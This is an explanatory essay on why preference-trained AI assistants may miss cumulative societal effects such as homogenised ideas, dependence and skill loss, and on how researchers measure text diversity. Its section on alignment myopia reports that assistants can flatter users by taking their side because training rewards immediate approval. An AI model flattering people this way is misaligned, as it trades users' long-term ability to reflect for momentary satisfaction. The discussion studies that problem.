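# Including the cumulative societal effects of widely used AI in alignment goals

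## What alignment training measures now and what it leaves out

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. An alignment goal is what a developer tries to make a system do, whether expressed as a reward during training, a constraint or a written rule. For chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, developers pursue these goals mostly by judging individual responses. This method can miss cumulative societal effects, which are changes in a population that build up over many uses of AI and may be invisible in any single use. If millions of people draft their letters with the same system, for example, letters may grow more alike. If students use it for their homework for years, some may never learn to do the work alone. Cumulative effects can also be good, as when a population learns more mathematics from an assistant's patient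 explanations.

### From two responses to an updated model

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, shows a large model given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has been through the later stages gives the name and the dates in office, then stops. Much of the manner of modern assistants comes from preference training, which trains a model to produce responses that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate more highly.

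In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the procedure that made the method famous. They hired 40 contractors and first had them write example answers to teach the system the question-and-answer format. The contractors then compared answers.

Suppose someone pastes in a spreadsheet formula that returns an error and asks for help. The model produces two responses. Response A gives the corrected formula, while Response B explains the mistake and invites the person to fix it. A rater reads both and picks A.

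One such choice teaches little, so developers collect many. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this step. They then fitted a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the two responses score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

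$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73%. Fitting the reward model adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After enough comparisons like the one above, the updated assistant gives corrected formulas more often and explains less. Developers also limit how strongly the training optimizes the score, because the score only approximates what people want and optimizing it too strongly makes answers worse.

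The method worked very well by its own measure, rater preference. Raters preferred the largest new model to GPT-3, its predecessor of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3.

But nobody in this process hears from the person with the spreadsheet again. The rater is a contractor who stands in for that person and whose job ends with the choice. Ouyang and colleagues did keep user IDs, which they used to limit each customer to 200 prompts and to keep training and test customers separate. No step checks whether the customer could repair a formula a month later, or how the colleague who inherited the spreadsheet fared. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

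*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that comparisons can only determine differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every possible response to a prompt does not change the choices the formula predicts. A reward model can therefore rank answers to a question without containing any information about whether the person was better off for having asked. That information would require a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system or with a different one, and raters do not see this counterfactual.

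Training methods have changed since 2022. Lambert now counts preference training as one of three families of later-stage training, along with imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The sources of preference labels have changed too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers alongside ordinary annotators. An automatic checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but like a human contractor, it has no information about what the proof's reader will be able to do a year later.

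### The charge of myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a November 2026 paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues argue that current training relies on an unsafe assumption that the response people like best now will also serve them best later. They use the term "alignment myopia" for optimising for immediate satisfaction while neglecting longer-term consequences.

Denton and colleagues argue that when an assistant's immediate benefits conflict with its later harms, training favours the benefits because ratings can capture them. The benefits, such as saved effort, a finished task or reassurance, arrive during the conversation. The harms that concern the researchers, which they group under cognition, relationships, emotion and identity, appear after months of use. Flattery is the clearest example. A response that takes the user's side in a quarrel feels supportive and earns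 approval, but repeated flattery may weaken the user's ability to reflect or to settle a conflict. Such changes in individuals can add up to changes in workplaces and social norms. Denton and colleagues think Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles, only partly solves the problem because it still generally judges isolated outputs.

The paper synthesises other researchers' studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its claim that ratings omit long-term effects follows from how the training works. The claim that this omission does harm is separate and empirical, because immediate ratings miss delayed benefits as well as delayed harms. For example, Denton and colleagues report that carefully designed AI tutoring can support learning over time, and that companion chatbots can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network.

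The paper describes model behaviours that come from training as "not the exclusive drivers" of the risks it discusses, and alignment as one point of intervention among many. For example, employers may come to expect more work, faster, once their staff have AI, and it is hard to see how retraining the model would relieve that pressure. The paper claims that training for momentary satisfaction can enable such harms or make them worse, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes them, and easier to defend.

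### What happened when recommender systems went long-term

Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video, song or post, had the same problem earlier. The first ones ranked items by predicted clicks, views and likes, but researchers and platforms realized that these signals often diverge from users' longer-term interests. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a review by authors from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, still described most recommender algorithms as myopic. Product teams managed long-term outcomes manually, typically by tracking purchases, subscriptions or retention (the share of users who come back).

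Companies have since automated much of this, and "long-term" still mostly means that people come back. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that predicts how many days out of the next 60 a listener will return to a given item. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an experiment on 24 million Pinterest users that improved retention, and justifies this goal on the grounds that sustained engagement typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions do.

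Meta has gone furthest in asking users directly. For *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected 63,708 survey answers in 18 countries. The paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value", but they asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one just shown, and used the answers to predict whether they came back the next day. The live test ran for 14 days. In a January 2026 engineering post, *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, Meta concedes that watch time misses people's true interests. It adds a survey about those interests, but the benefit it names is again that people return to the app more often.

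YouTube is a partial exception, since its target is satisfaction. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking system that maximises "long-term user satisfaction" across the whole platform. The system trains continuously on what users did over the past few days, and its designers tested it in experiments lasting on the order of a week. The first version beat the old system by 0.21% on the satisfaction measure. Experiments of that length cover more than immediate clicks, but they are still short for finding out how a video habit affects someone.

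Retention serves here as a proxy for a long-run outcome that cannot be measured now. It is a poor proxy because people also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have nowhere else to go. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes a different standard, which is what users want when they think deliberately about their future, checked by outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control. But surveys reach only a small subset of users, and Stray and colleagues note that no more than a few percent of users ever use most recommender controls.

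This precedent is a concern for assistants because dependence, meaning reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to manage without AI, would raise retention. A developer who replaced instant ratings with a 60-day return rate would be measuring over a longer period, but could end up rewarding the dependence that the longer period was meant to detect.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) considers the objection that companies train on preferences because people adopt only products that please them, so any other goal is sound in theory but unachievable in practice. It replies that the current market equilibrium is temporary, and that the downstream harms of pleasing people could create pressure for change. The history of recommender systems supports the objection better than the reply. Pinterest's engineers found that deliberately making recommendations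 more varied cut clicks and saves by more than 1%, and they treated this as a trade-off to manage.

### Why the number of users matters

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by Alphabet's count, up from 650 million a year earlier. If some tendency in Gemini's responses changed what one user in a thousand believes or does, it would affect a million people, but a rater comparing two responses could not detect the effect.

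Size is only part of the difficulty, because some effects appear only across many responses. Suppose two strangers ask for a wedding speech and receive nearly the same excellent one. Each speech deserves its high score, but something is lost because they are so similar, and a reward model that scores one prompt and one response at a time cannot detect that. Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of texts, ideas or opinions across a population, could therefore continue while every rating improved. The errors of a single widely used model also do not cancel out, as the quirks of a million separate advisers might.

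Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report, write that raters' preferences may determine how a model treats people quite unlike the raters. They also expect that developers will put users ahead of non-users, especially where the harm to non-users is diffuse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that alignment requirements should grow with a system's influence. It also acknowledges that once designers consider how a system changes what people want, they must judge which changes are improvements, and that preference data can't make that judgment for them.

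### Is this alignment at all?

Researchers disagree over whether "alignment" should cover societal effects, partly because including them requires a view about what counts as improvement. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a June conference paper on the term's competing meanings, suggests asking of any definition what is supposed to be aligned, and with what.

On the narrow view of alignment, which Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what its developer or user wants. Their leading example is the work of Ouyang and colleagues, who set out to make models follow the user's intent. On the broad view, Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in actual use, create or worsen undesirable trends in society, such as homogenisation. A recommender that maximises clicks as its designers asked but fosters addiction is aligned on the narrow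 view and misaligned on the broad one. Jha and colleagues treat concern about future systems seizing control as a separate ideal.

The narrow view has advantages. Gabriel and colleagues reject it as incomplete, but they still call following instructions as the user means them perhaps the most straightforward option. Developers can test whether a model does this. The narrow view also lets people judge what is good for them, whereas the broad view could lead a few large companies to decide which social trends are undesirable. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that claims about society also require more speculation than claims about whether a model completed a task.

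Gabriel and colleagues argue for a broad view of alignment as a relation between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, for instance the user at the expense of society. Their view also covers harms that benefit nobody, such as the gradual loss of cognitive skills, which an assistant could cause while following every instruction faithfully. But a system that unduly limits a user's freedom for the sake of a collective goal also counts as misaligned.

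Jha and colleagues expect conflicts between the two views, though they grant that some work, such as filtering training data or having outsiders evaluate models, can serve both. For example, making a model flatter users less may mean training it to refuse or contradict some of them, and a person worried about concentrated power could see that as giving developers a way to override people's own commitments. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not count how often such conflicts arise.

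Part of the disagreement disappears once a developer adopts a societal aim. If a company decides that its assistant should not leave students less able to write unaided, an assistant that has this effect also fails the narrow test, because it doesn't do what its developer intends. The harder disagreement is over who may set such aims. Under the narrow view, developers and users decide, while Gabriel and colleagues would use principles reached through a fair process of public deliberation.

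## Stating the effect: outcome, population, period and comparison

The worry that "AI makes everyone think alike" is too vague as stated for a study to confirm or refute. It doesn't specify what counts as thinking alike, who "everyone" is, how long the change takes or what would have happened without AI. It also implies that thinking alike is bad, which depends on what people come to agree about. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a test of a single response usually has a clear target and a repeatable score. To study changes in people, researchers must first choose an outcome, a duration, a baseline and the size of change that matters.

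A measurable version of the worry might be that, over two years, adults in one country gave less varied answers to a fixed set of policy questions than they would have if their AI assistants had not volunteered opinions. This would be bad because people lost sight of reasonable alternatives. A researcher who changes any part of this claim may get a different result.

### The parts of a claim

Whether a study finds an effect can depend on which outcome it measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' literal text grew more alike, mostly in variable names and routine steps such as loading data, but there was no significant narrowing in how contestants approached the problems.

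The sharpest change was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% at ChatGPT's release to 92% in May 2026. Someone who counted only seeds would report near-total convergence, even though a comparison of methods would show almost none. Burtch attributes this difference to contestants telling the assistant which algorithm they want and leaving the small choices to it. The null result on methods is not conclusive, since contests with more AI-written comments had somewhat more similar approaches on one of two measures.

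Texts written with an AI assistant can also become more similar even if the people writing them do not. To detect a change in people, researchers need to study something people produce without the assistant. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examines unscripted spoken English and finds that some of the words AI models overuse have become more common in it. The paper acknowledges that these words may have been spreading already and that AI may only have sped this up.

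The population matters because averages can hide opposite effects. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest. They add that searching subgroups for one that was harmed can produce unreliable findings, so researchers should name the groups in advance. It also matters whether the claim is about the average work or all works taken together. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a study of an art platform where the average novelty of a piece fell, yet artists who used AI added more novel work in total because they produced more.

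*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the length of the period in calendar time matters as well as the amount of conversation. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring a topic, while the same ten mentions over ten weeks may indicate a growing problem. The controlled trials it describes lasted three to twelve weeks, which is a short period on which to base a claim about skill or belief.

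The comparison depends on the decision at hand. A historian may want to know how a society with AI differs from one without it. A developer cannot abolish AI, and mostly needs to know how its present assistant compares with a version that has one behaviour changed. A randomised experiment can identify the effect of assigning people to a chatbot, but identifying the effect of the conversation itself takes further assumptions. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) imagines a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same uncivil chatbot, who will probably have very different conversations with it. The effect of assignment is often the useful one for a developer, who chooses which model to release but has much less control over what people discuss with it.

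### Lost skill and lost variety

Some cumulative effects are sums of individual changes. If a million people each become a little worse at mental arithmetic, a researcher can test each person and add up the losses, because each loss exists regardless of anyone else's. Variety can't be measured one person at a time, because it consists of differences between people. *One Tool, One Taste?* defines diversity as a property of the population, namely how spread out its members are.

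*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters as more people adopt AI. In the study, people wrote very short stories and proposed creative hypotheses, for instance about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. In the printed sample answers, people working alone suggested aliens draining the stars' energy, a passing cloud, and an artist erasing an illusion. The AI working alone suggested three versions of a dark matter explanation. Help from the AI generally raised the quality of the work, as judged by human raters, but made the collection less varied. Variety fell most steeply in the case where people simply copy the AI's text.

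Suppose a fraction $x$ of the population uses the AI. Average quality then moves in a straight line between its value for people working alone and its value for AI users. Variety is the average difference between two people's work, so it depends on pairs:

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{alone}} + x^2 D_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x) D_{\text{mixed}}$$

The first term covers pairs in which neither person uses the AI, the second covers pairs in which both do, and the third covers pairs with one of each. Now assume, for simplicity, that an AI user's work differs from a non-user's as much as two non-users' work differs. The formula reduces to

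$$D(x) = D_{\text{alone}} - x^2 (D_{\text{alone}} - D_{\text{AI}})$$

When 10% of people use the AI, the population has 10% of the eventual gain in quality but only 1% of the eventual loss of variety. At 50% adoption, the figures are 50% and 25%. An early trial could easily detect the gain in quality but miss the loss of variety. If AI-assisted work is unlike anything people produce alone, variety rises at first because the first adopters add something new.

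The loss depends on how the AI is designed and used. Nguyen and colleagues found that it shrank when the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas, and when people could work through ideas with it in smaller steps.

### A small pull, repeated

The same distinction applies to opinions. Suppose views on some question lie on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), with a mean of 0, and each time people use an assistant, their opinions move 10% of the way towards the mean. An opinion $x$ becomes $0.9x$, so someone at +2 moves to 1.8 and someone at −1 moves to −0.9. Nobody moves by more than 0.2, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

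The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, falls by 19%, to $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of its former value. After ten rounds it has fallen by about 88%, to $0.81^{10} \approx 0.12$ of the original. The person who began at +2 is now at about 0.7.

The mean stays at 0 throughout, so a poll that reported only the average would show no change. If each use instead moved everyone 0.1 towards "in favour", every person would have changed but the variance would be the same as before. To determine the effect on the group, a researcher therefore has to know who moved in which direction, as well as how far.

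The 88% figure assumes that, between uses, nobody returns towards an earlier view and no friend, newspaper or event creates fresh disagreement. In practice, these things probably do happen. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) applies models of opinion change to groups of AI agents and describes two standard ones. In the DeGroot model, each member of a network adopts a weighted average of the neighbours' opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, members also stay partly attached to their initial opinions, and the group usually does not reach consensus.

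Even a slight attachment to original opinions greatly changes the predicted loss of variety. If people drift halfway back to their original opinion after each pull, the variance settles about 17% below its starting value, however many rounds follow. If they drift only a tenth of the way back, it settles about 72% below. A forecast of lost variety thus depends heavily on how far people drift back, which single-conversation studies do not measure. That tendency also need not stay constant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates people who grow less stubborn as their peers' views move away from their own, and who use AI less as their own opinions become more extreme.

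The example also assumes that everyone moves towards the same point. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly adapt to an AI system and examines when a personalised system can preserve the differences between them that a shared system would erode.

### Two lists of long-term effects

A developer might also track outcomes other than opinion and variety. Denton and colleagues treat cognition, relationships, emotion and identity as facets of well-being. Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-term risks of chatbots into socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic (concerning belief) and clinical risks. Remi Denton and Roma Patel worked on both papers, so where the lists agree, the agreement is not independent confirmation.

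| Area | Denton and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and skill | Cognitive capacity: weaker recall, judgement and learning; ideas growing alike; less shared knowledge | Cognitive: skills that fade without practice; misplaced trust in AI |
| Relationships and feelings | Social health and affective well-being: weaker social skills, withdrawal, emotional dependency, a more volatile public mood | Socio-affective: attachment to a chatbot; emotional reliance that hinders human relationships |
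| Beliefs and values | No facet of its own | Epistemic: delusions, converging ideologies, persuasion spread over many sessions, shifting goals |
| Sense of self | Identity and agency: less trust in oneself, less sense of owning one's work, unsettled professional identity | No category of its own |
| Illness and addiction | No facet of its own | Clinical: mental-health problems, compulsive use |

Denton and colleagues mention delusional thinking and users who unconsciously adopt an AI's beliefs, but they classify both under identity. A gradual shift in a country's political opinions doesn't fit naturally into their scheme, which is a serious gap if the worry is that people will think alike. Mitchell and colleagues cover such a shift as "ideological convergence". This is their only entry that extends to a whole population, and the others describe effects on individual users. Their list therefore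 omits the collective effects that Denton and colleagues trace for every facet, such as ideas growing alike across a society, or people contributing less to shared knowledge because they learn less themselves.

Neither table has a place for delayed benefits, such as a language that someone learned with an assistant and still speaks five years later. Denton and colleagues' table sets near-term value against long-term risks, and Mitchell and colleagues' table contains only risks. Denton and colleagues do discuss some lasting benefits in their text, but a developer who copied either table into a monitoring plan would look for harms and miss delayed benefits.

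Mitchell and colleagues explain why each effect takes time, which helps in choosing a period. Skills fade through lack of practice, so the loss doesn't appear within any single session. Persuasion can be so slight in each session that a detector checking one session at a time finds nothing. Studying skill loss therefore calls for a test of ability months later, while studying persuasion calls for a record of many conversations with the same person.

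Neither list has a separate category for people who are affected by AI without using it. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) includes them by distinguishing harm to individuals, groups, third parties and society. A third party might be someone whose partner behaves differently in arguments because of a chatbot.

### People who do not use AI

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, borrow a distinction from air pollution research. Ambient exposure is the amount of a pollutant in the shared air, and personal exposure is the amount one person takes in. For AI, personal exposure means using it oneself, such as by asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure means being affected by other people's or institutions' use of it. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may still have an insurer that decides claims with AI, or a doctor who relies on an AI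 diagnostic tool.

Parikh and colleagues analyse a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The other 43% can still be affected by AI, because other people's use is part of their surroundings. This interference biases simple comparisons of users with non-users. The right remedy also depends on whose use causes the effect. Better education might change how people use a chatbot, but it does little for someone whose insurer uses one.

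Parikh and colleagues note limits to the comparison with pollution. AI can help as well as harm, and moderate use might be good for people while extreme use is bad. The two kinds of exposure also overlap, as when someone chooses to read health advice in a feed that an algorithm has ranked.

The evidence on non-users so far is mixed. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports negotiation games in which players could use AI help. Where the AI could negotiate on a player's behalf, players who never used it did 21.6% better than players in all-human games, and better on average than the AI users they played against, because the AI's proposals benefited everyone in the game. Where the AI only advised or coached, users weakened its suggestions and non-users gained nothing. Players chose whether to use the AI, so some of the 21.6% may reflect which players chose not to.

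*Directional AI Advice* (2026) found no such spillover in an experiment that gave some patients a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The doctors did not treat their other patients differently, and any effect on their practice disappeared once the experiment ended. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes harm among people who shared an account. They found each other's private prompts about their disagreements and used them in confrontations.

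### When agreement and reliance are good

People often ask for advice because they want to change their minds, and Li and colleagues insist that a change in a user is not by itself evidence of harm. A claim of harm needs a stated standard that others can examine. Deciding who may set that standard for a whole society is a political question.

Greater agreement can mean that a population has learned something or that it has picked up an error, and no measure of variety can distinguish the two. Suppose the question on the earlier opinion scale has a correct answer, +0.5, and in each round the assistant pulls everyone 10% of the way towards its own answer instead of the mean. If the assistant is right, ten rounds move the average opinion from 0 to about 0.33. If its answer is −1, they move the average to about −0.65. The variance falls by the same 88% in both cases.

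Accuracy can distinguish them, and so can the pattern of people's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that a crowd's combined judgement gets worse when its members' errors are correlated, and that AI is a single authoritative source which many people consult in private. This does not mean that more disagreement is always better. By a well-known theorem, a crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, but *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) warns that this is only an algebraic identity, in which no term can change alone, so it does not show that variety is a benefit in itself. In the original example, everyone moves towards the mean, which leaves the crowd's average and its error unchanged but makes the members' own estimates more accurate on average.

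Many questions of taste, politics and value have no established correct answer. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity has meaning only in a given context, and that the people concerned must specify which differences matter to them. Rios-Sialer also gives reasons to protect rare views in particular: unusual cases can teach something about the whole, rare events can dominate outcomes, and minorities can vanish from the record. Useful evidence would include whether people can still describe the positions they have abandoned, and whether they keep their new view after hearing a good case against it. Convergence on arbitrary choices, such as Kaggle contestants settling on the number 42, is also informative because it can't be explained by people discovering a better option.

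Reliance raises a similar problem, since people may spend the effort they save on something they value more. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) analysed browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points but did not change the time spent on productive online tasks, such as education and job searches. They conclude that ChatGPT made households roughly twice as efficient at those tasks and left them better off.

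Calling more leisure browsing a better use of time is a value judgement. An economist who treats people's choices as a guide to their welfare will count it as a gain, while a parent watching a teenager may not. The data also exclude phone use and offline activity, and they record how long people spent but not what they achieved. The efficiency figure comes from an economic model that fills this gap.

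To tell useful reliance from dependence, a researcher would need to test what people can do without the AI after months of use, and ask whether they will ever need to do it. Losing the ability to format a bibliography by hand may not matter. Losing professional judgement is more serious because, as Denton and colleagues observe, people need expertise to supervise an AI, and relying on the AI can erode that same expertise. Two students who each finish an essay in half the time leave much the same browsing record even if only one of them understands the subject, but an exam without the assistant would show the difference.

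## Measuring whether texts, ideas and information are becoming more alike

To measure homogenisation, researchers usually collect texts on the same subject, turn each text into a list of numbers called a vector, and calculate how similar the vectors are. They then compare the result with the similarity of texts that people wrote without AI. This comparison is the hardest step, and one of the best-known studies omits it.

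The result also depends on whose texts the researchers collect. A chatbot may give everyone similar answers, people who use those answers may hand in similar work, and people may come to write and speak more alike even when they aren't using a chatbot. Evidence of one of these does not establish the others, because people edit, reject and combine what a model gives them.

### Turning texts into a score

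The vectors usually come from an embedding model, a neural network that places texts with related meanings close together. One widely used embedding model from OpenAI gives each text 1,536 numbers. The similarity of two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average over every pair in a collection of $n$ texts:

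$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

A higher average means a more uniform collection, but a value such as 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that gives the effective number of distinct items instead. It starts from a table $K$ that lists the similarity of every text to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is

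$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Suppose a collection has four texts. The first two are identical, as are the last two, and the two pairs have nothing in common. The eigenvalues are then ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is $\exp(\ln 2) = 2$. If no two of the four texts have anything in common, each eigenvalue is ¼ and the score is 4.

| Four texts | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi score |
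|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.5 | about 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.33 | 2 |
| All wholly different | 0 | 4 |

Friedman and Dieng point out that average similarity becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large collection made up of equal groups of identical texts, going from two groups to four lowers the average from about 0.5 to 0.25, a drop that is easy to detect. Going from 40 groups to 80 lowers it only from about 0.025 to 0.0125. The Vendi score doubles in both cases.

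There are many other measures, and they can give conflicting results for the same texts. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 of them. The researchers distinguish three properties: variety in a narrow sense, balance and disparity. A library that covers fifty subjects has more variety than one that covers ten. A library has poor balance if nine in ten of its books are about one subject, and low disparity if all its subjects are kinds of sport. The researchers built collections of 10,000 items in which only one of these properties changed at a time, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the counterpart of mean similarity, is the most popular measure, but several others performed better on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which is computed from a network linking the texts, performed best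 overall. Disparity was the hardest property to detect.

### How a change can appear or disappear

A change in what people write about can look like a change in how they write. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that AI responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72.

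Imagine an online forum with those similarities, where half the posts are about cooking and half about football. Two random posts share a subject half the time, so the average similarity is about 0.4. If the people who post about cooking leave, the average rises to 0.7, although nobody has changed how they write. The average can also fall while posts on each subject become more alike. Suppose a football forum gains an equal number of cooking posts, and the similarity within each subject rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The forum's average still falls from 0.7 to about 0.46. Researchers can avoid both errors by comparing only texts that answer the same prompt.

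Scores also depend on the embedding model. If four texts express four different ideas but the embedding model rates every pair at 0.7, their Vendi score is about 2.2 rather than 4. Rankings can be more stable than scores. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) ranked ways of getting varied opinions from AI models, then repeated the analysis with two other embedding models. The new rankings correlated closely with the original (0.88 to 0.96).

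Embeddings can also miss differences in meaning. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not.

Length and sample size also complicate measurements of similarity. A long answer can mention several ideas, so two long answers may overlap where two short ones would each have given a different idea. Schaeffer and colleagues faced this problem when they reworded a prompt in five ways to get more varied answers, and the new answers ranged from about three-quarters to three times the original length. Length could not explain their result, since the wording that increased variety most produced the shortest answers.

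To control for sample size, Yao drew equal numbers of opinions from each condition. Models that answered in the voice of a person with a detailed biography gave about 40% fewer opinions per question than models with no persona, but in samples of equal size their opinions fell into 13% to 61% more categories. Yao also extracted the opinions from each response before comparing them, because remarks such as "I agree with your point" in a group discussion would otherwise have affected the similarity scores.

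### Similar answers from different companies

The popularity of chatbots would be less of a threat to variety if AI models from different companies gave very different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers differ, using 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models.

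The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the two models' advertisements for a line of phone cases shared several phrases. Two models in the Qwen family wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success. Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote.

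It is hard to say how alarming these numbers are, because the study has no human answers to the same requests. Jiang and colleagues report that responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note in the current version of their paper that this only gives a sense of the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a stricter comparison. An average of 0.71 between two models is about what they found for pairs of responses that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, the level they say Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

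The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 newer models the same request, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. In the data they obtained from the original researchers, the share was 90.2%. *Artificial Hivemind* describes the responses as forming two clusters, but Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this, though they agree that one idea dominates. However, the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it just as often.

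It is now difficult to measure whether texts are becoming more alike, because answers collected from people online may have been written by AI. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them and did not use the data. Researchers who want a human baseline now need either texts from before ChatGPT or a way to verify that people wrote the new ones.

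Their test of reworded prompts also shows why it helps to count ideas directly. Telling the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery made its responses much more varied by the embedding measures, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

### Whether newer models give a wider range of information

Wright and colleagues counted claims about the world instead of comparing whole responses. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons, and people and events from 12 countries. They used 200 kinds of request for each topic, such as asking for an essay. This produced 1.7 million responses, which another AI model broke down into 70 million claims.

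They then grouped claims that meant the same thing. Two claims belonged together if each implied the other, so that a statement and its denial would count separately. The final score has the same form as the Vendi score, but uses the share $p_i$ of claims in each group:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that spread its claims evenly over 1,000 groups would score 1,000. The researchers adjusted the samples so that each covered a similar share of the claims its source could yield, because a varied source keeps yielding new claims as sampling continues.

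Variety increased substantially over about three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high for variety as GPT-4o. This is evidence that models don't inevitably become more uniform with each generation.

But every model scored below a Google search. The researchers applied the same procedure to up to 40 top search results for each topic. Search averaged 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. They consider this difference of almost 19% a lower bound, partly because they sampled the search results less completely. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so later models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

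The comparison applies to what a population could encounter, rather than what one person would, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages or asks the same question in 200 ways. The score does not measure whether the claims are true or relevant.

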